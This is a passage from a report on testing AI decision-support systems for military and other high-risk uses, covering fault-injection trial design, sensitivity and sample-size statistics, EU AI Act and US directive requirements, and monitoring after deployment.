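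| Several wrong in agreement | Lower the altitude from both radars by 5,000 feet | A radio call |

They test each of the four conditions with a deadline of 60 or 16 seconds, and with the software's advice shown or withheld, which makes 16 combinations. Each crew judges one hostile and one friendly aircraft in every combination, so 24 crews produce 768 scored cases, or 48 per combination.

Testers should introduce faults at the sensor or the data link, so that the faults test the input checks, the fusion software and the confidence calculation as they would at sea. Changing the label on the screen would test only the crew. When testers withhold the advice from the crew, the software should keep running in the background so that they can compare its answer with the crew's on the same case.

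Some aircraft are easier to identify than others, so half the crews should see each aircraft with advice and half without. The testers should also shuffle the order of the cases.

A bigger difficulty is that 24 of each crew's 32 scored cases contain a fault, so crews will soon expect one. Mixing in 96 fault-free cases lowers the share to 24 in 128, or 19%. At two minutes a case, the test then takes each crew just over four hours. Even 19% is probably far above the rate in service, so the testers should look separately at how each crew handles its first fault, because the crew won't yet have learned to expect faults.

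The crew should also do the rest of their job during the test, because handling one alarm at a time in a quiet room is much easier. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research in which intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day and 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Common mistake |
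|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught | Right final decisions, divided by the cases in which the advice was wrong | Dividing by all cases, which makes failures look rare |
| Right advice rejected | Wrong final decisions, divided by the cases in which the advice was right | Counting people who already agreed with the advice |
| Sensitivity | The formula below | Mistaking general suspicion for better judgement |
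| Decision time | From the contact's appearance on the screen to the order | Leaving out decisions that came too late |
| Person alone, system alone, both together | Share of right decisions on the same cases | Comparing results from different cases |

The calculations assume that the right answer in every case is either "hostile" or "friendly". If crews may also answer "cannot identify", the testers should count those answers separately and decide beforehand when to accept them.

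Sensitivity combines the first two measures:

d′ = z(wrong advice caught) − z(right advice rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%, −0.84 for 20% and −1.28 for 10%.

Suppose a crew rejects 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. After a briefing on the dangers of automation, it rejects 90% of wrong advice but also 20% of right advice, and d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, again 2.12. The briefing has made the crew more suspicious but no better at telling wrong advice from right. If a second, independent sensor lets the crew reject 90% of wrong advice and only 10% of right advice, d′ rises to 2.56 because the crew has become better at telling the two apart.

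The formula assumes that the evidence for good and bad advice follows bell curves of equal width. It also gives no usable result when a crew scores exactly 0% or 100%, which can easily happen when each crew sees only a few cases. Testers then have to pool the crews or apply a standard correction.

For decision time, the slow crews matter more than the average. With a mean of 12 seconds, one crew in ten may still take 18 seconds and miss a 16-second deadline.

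The comparison between the operator alone, the system alone, and the two together needs a separate result for each input condition. The invented figures below show the number of correct decisions out of 48 at the short deadline.

| Input | Crew alone | System alone | Crew with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38 | 46 | 45 |
| Stale | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| One sensor wrong | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Several wrong in agreement | 33 | 12 | 19 |
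| Total out of 192 | 144 (75%) | 138 (72%) | 147 (77%) |

Crews with advice do best overall. But when several sensors give consistent but wrong readings, the advice cuts the crews' right decisions from 33 to 19. In those cases, the software gave 36 wrong recommendations and 12 right ones. If the crews accepted 11 of the right ones, they caught only eight of the wrong ones.

The totals don't predict performance in service either, because the test gives every condition the same number of cases. To forecast performance, the navy would have to weight each row by how often its condition occurs, once for an ordinary month and again for a day of heavy interference.

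### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure is expensive. The navy would then need about 473 trials in all, instead of 300, to support the same 1%.

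Only trials in which a failure could have occurred help to estimate its rate. In the sixteen-combination test, if the advice is wrong for one of the two aircraft that each crew sees in a combination, that combination gives 24 chances to follow wrong advice, one per crew. Even if no crew followed it, the navy could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 12%. A test of this size can expose a serious weakness like the one in the last row, but it can't show that a failure is rare. The navy could assign extra crews to the most worrying combination, which is probably several sensors giving the same wrong reading, a short deadline and advice on the screen.

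Repeated trials with the same operators support less than the raw number suggests, because a person who trusts the software too much will do so again and again. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (always the same).

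| 300 trials without a failure | ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate supported, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 operators, 1 trial each | – | 300 | Below 1.0% |
| 30 operators, 10 trials each | 0.2 | 107 | Below 2.8% |
| 10 operators, 30 trials each | 0.2 | 44 | Below 6.6% |
| 30 operators, 10 trials each | 1 | 30 | Below 9.5% |

The ρ of 0.2 is an assumption, and we can't estimate it from a run with no failures. Zero would be a poor guess, given how consistently some people followed bad advice in the puzzle experiment. Reusing a few scenarios causes a similar problem, since testing 300 crews on the same decoy shows only how crews handle that decoy.

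Testing with deliberate faults takes far fewer engagements than waiting for faults to occur. If a fault occurs in 1 engagement in 1,000 and crews follow the resulting bad advice at most 12% of the time, the combined rate is at most 12 in 100,000. Showing that with faults at their natural rate would take about 25,000 engagements in which no crew followed such advice. However, the calculation depends on knowing how often the fault occurs, and an enemy who is spoofing the sensors can choose that rate.

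### Recent tests and untried proposals

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover part of this design. GMV tried its ground monitor on real jamming and spoofing, but the published results don't cover crews who had to act on its alerts. Hua and colleagues varied the viewing time and planted errors in the advice, but didn't corrupt the photographs. Kahn and colleagues hid parts of the aircraft and randomised whether the advice was right, but gave everyone a short deadline. The simulated convoy experiment included lost drones and links, but wasn't about wrong recommendations.

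None of these four experiments fed faulty sensor data into working software and had operators use the output under both a normal and a short deadline. A buyer can't make up for this by combining their results, because the tasks and the people differ too much.

Some of the more attractive safeguards are also still proposals. Conklin and colleagues describe software for a submarine sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. It would estimate the sailor's workload from the state of the boat, such as its depth or the number of nearby vessels, and handle more of the low-value alerts itself when the workload is high. To keep the sailor from trusting it blindly, the software would save every case it handled alone for later audit and regularly send the sailor a case it could have handled. They call the second protection forced-review sampling and give no trial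 results for it. They describe their central claim, that the boat's situation predicts how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis.

Forced review is unlikely to catch many errors directly. If the software handles 1,000 cases alone and gets five wrong, a random sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five. Forced review might still keep operators alert. Testers could measure this by giving some crews forced reviews for a month and others none, then presenting both groups with the same faults. The test should also include decoys, because more than 15 contacts counts as high workload in the proposal, and an enemy might be able to reduce what the sailor sees by creating false contacts.

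Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also call for tests in realistic scenarios, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation. These tests would help show whether such a review is workable, since it may take longer than the crew has.

### What the rules require

By late 2026 none of the main rules below set a pass mark for decisions made with corrupted data, or a minimum review time.

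| Rule | Position in December 2026 | On corrupted data | On short deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | High-risk systems must comply from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to detect anomalies; no set test | People must be able to override; no minimum time |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Same dates | Systems must be "as resilient as possible"; no list of faults or pass mark | Nothing specific |
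| EU aviation law | Future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's requirements into account | Left to those rules | Left to those rules |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No test for decision support | No review time for decision support |

#### The EU AI Act

The human oversight rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, come close to addressing this subject. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and asks suppliers to enable operators to "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone may help no more than the briefing did in the sensitivity example. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the law, by focusing on suppliers, doesn't adequately address design and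 context as causes of the bias. Deadlines are part of that context, and the organisation using the system often sets them.

An override button that operators have six seconds to use might also satisfy a literal reading of Article 14. But the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which allows a stricter reading. A supplier who has measured how long operators take to decide will be much better able to argue that its system complies.

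The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists duties to limit the effect of faults, resist attacks and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. But it doesn't specify which conditions the stated accuracy must cover, so a supplier could try to meet that duty with a figure from clean data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

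Technical standards could fill in the details, and a system that meets the official ones is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

The delay is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Suppliers can keep selling a model that is already on the market by then without meeting the new requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply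 by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption could give suppliers a reason to put off a redesign that would make a system safer.

The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one factor in whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software meant only for "user assistance" does not count as having a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so decision support can still qualify.

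The Act does not apply to systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Maven and a ship's combat system would therefore fall outside it. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same software to a hospital or an airport has to follow the Act there.

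#### Aircraft and medical devices

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Commission could therefore specify a precise test for spoofed inputs or no test. A conventional terrain warning follows fixed rules, so it may not count as AI.

Medical devices are subject to both medical device law and the AI Act. For a glucose monitor with a high-risk AI component, Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act would apply from August 2028. The Commission can relax AI Act requirements that device law already covers equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Neither article specifies how many falsely low readings the manufacturer should include in a trial with patients.

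#### The US directive

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, such as a missile battery in automatic mode, but not software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and to name one person as accountable for each engagement that uses it.

The boundary is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update to the definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Review time adds to the difficulty, because a system that leaves too little time for review is in effect automatic, whatever its label.

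US rules may become more specific. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that the defence budget law for 2026 set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. They want more testing to start before that framework is ready.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Since the law leaves so much open, the buyer has to put the requirements into the contract. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, from a German research institute, is a reasonable start. It asks for documented error rates and limits, and for recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. For a system that people use against the clock, a reviewer should also ask for:

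- The list of faults, where the testers introduced each one, and who chose them. Someone other than the designers should have chosen at least some.
- Results for every combination of input, deadline and advice, as counts rather than percentages alone.
- The number of operators, the number of trials each completed, and how many of those trials contained wrong advice.
- Decision times for the slowest tenth of crews, and the number of decisions that came too late.
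- Every trial the testers discarded, with the reason.
- Proof that the version they tested is the version on delivery, including any compression of the model.

The buyer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. One sensible rule is that crews with advice must not do clearly worse in any combination than crews without it. The system in the invented table would break that rule.

A system that fails one combination may still be acceptable. CSET recommends that commanders authorise decision support for a particular time, place and context. The navy in the example could accept the software for normal use and switch off its advice whenever independent evidence suggests that both radars are wrong. It would have to test that arrangement too, because the crew may not notice that the advice is off, or may be out of practice at working without it.

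### Monitoring after deployment

Enemies change their methods, sensors wear out and crews get used to the software, so test results go out of date. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from use. The Commission must publish guidance on how to plan this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. A false recommendation that the crew catches in time would not count, so the supplier's own monitoring has to collect such cases.

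For each recommendation, the log should hold the raw sensor data, the condition of the sensors, the advice and its confidence, what the operator did and when, and the true situation once it is known. Engineers can use the raw data to replay old cases through each new version of the software. The log also needs to cover uneventful use, so that engineers can tell whether ten caught errors came from 100 recommendations or 100,000.

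A change in how often operators overrule the advice can be an early warning. Suppose crews normally overrule 5% of recommendations, or about 10 in 200, and one month they overrule 22 of 200. Chance would rarely produce a jump that large if the cases are independent. The cause might be spoofing, a faulty update or crews losing trust after a well-publicised accident, and someone has to examine the 22 cases to find out. A fall to two deserves the same attention, because the crews may have stopped checking the advice.

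Crews also need regular practice with faults on a simulator that isn't connected to the live system, so that training data can't cause a false alarm as it did in 1979.

CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators, regular recertification of units and an officer in each unit who records AI errors and user mistakes. The buyer should also require a new test outside that schedule after events such as a software update, a sensor replacement or a new form of jamming. It should name who can switch the advice off and agree in advance how many unexplained errors justify doing so.
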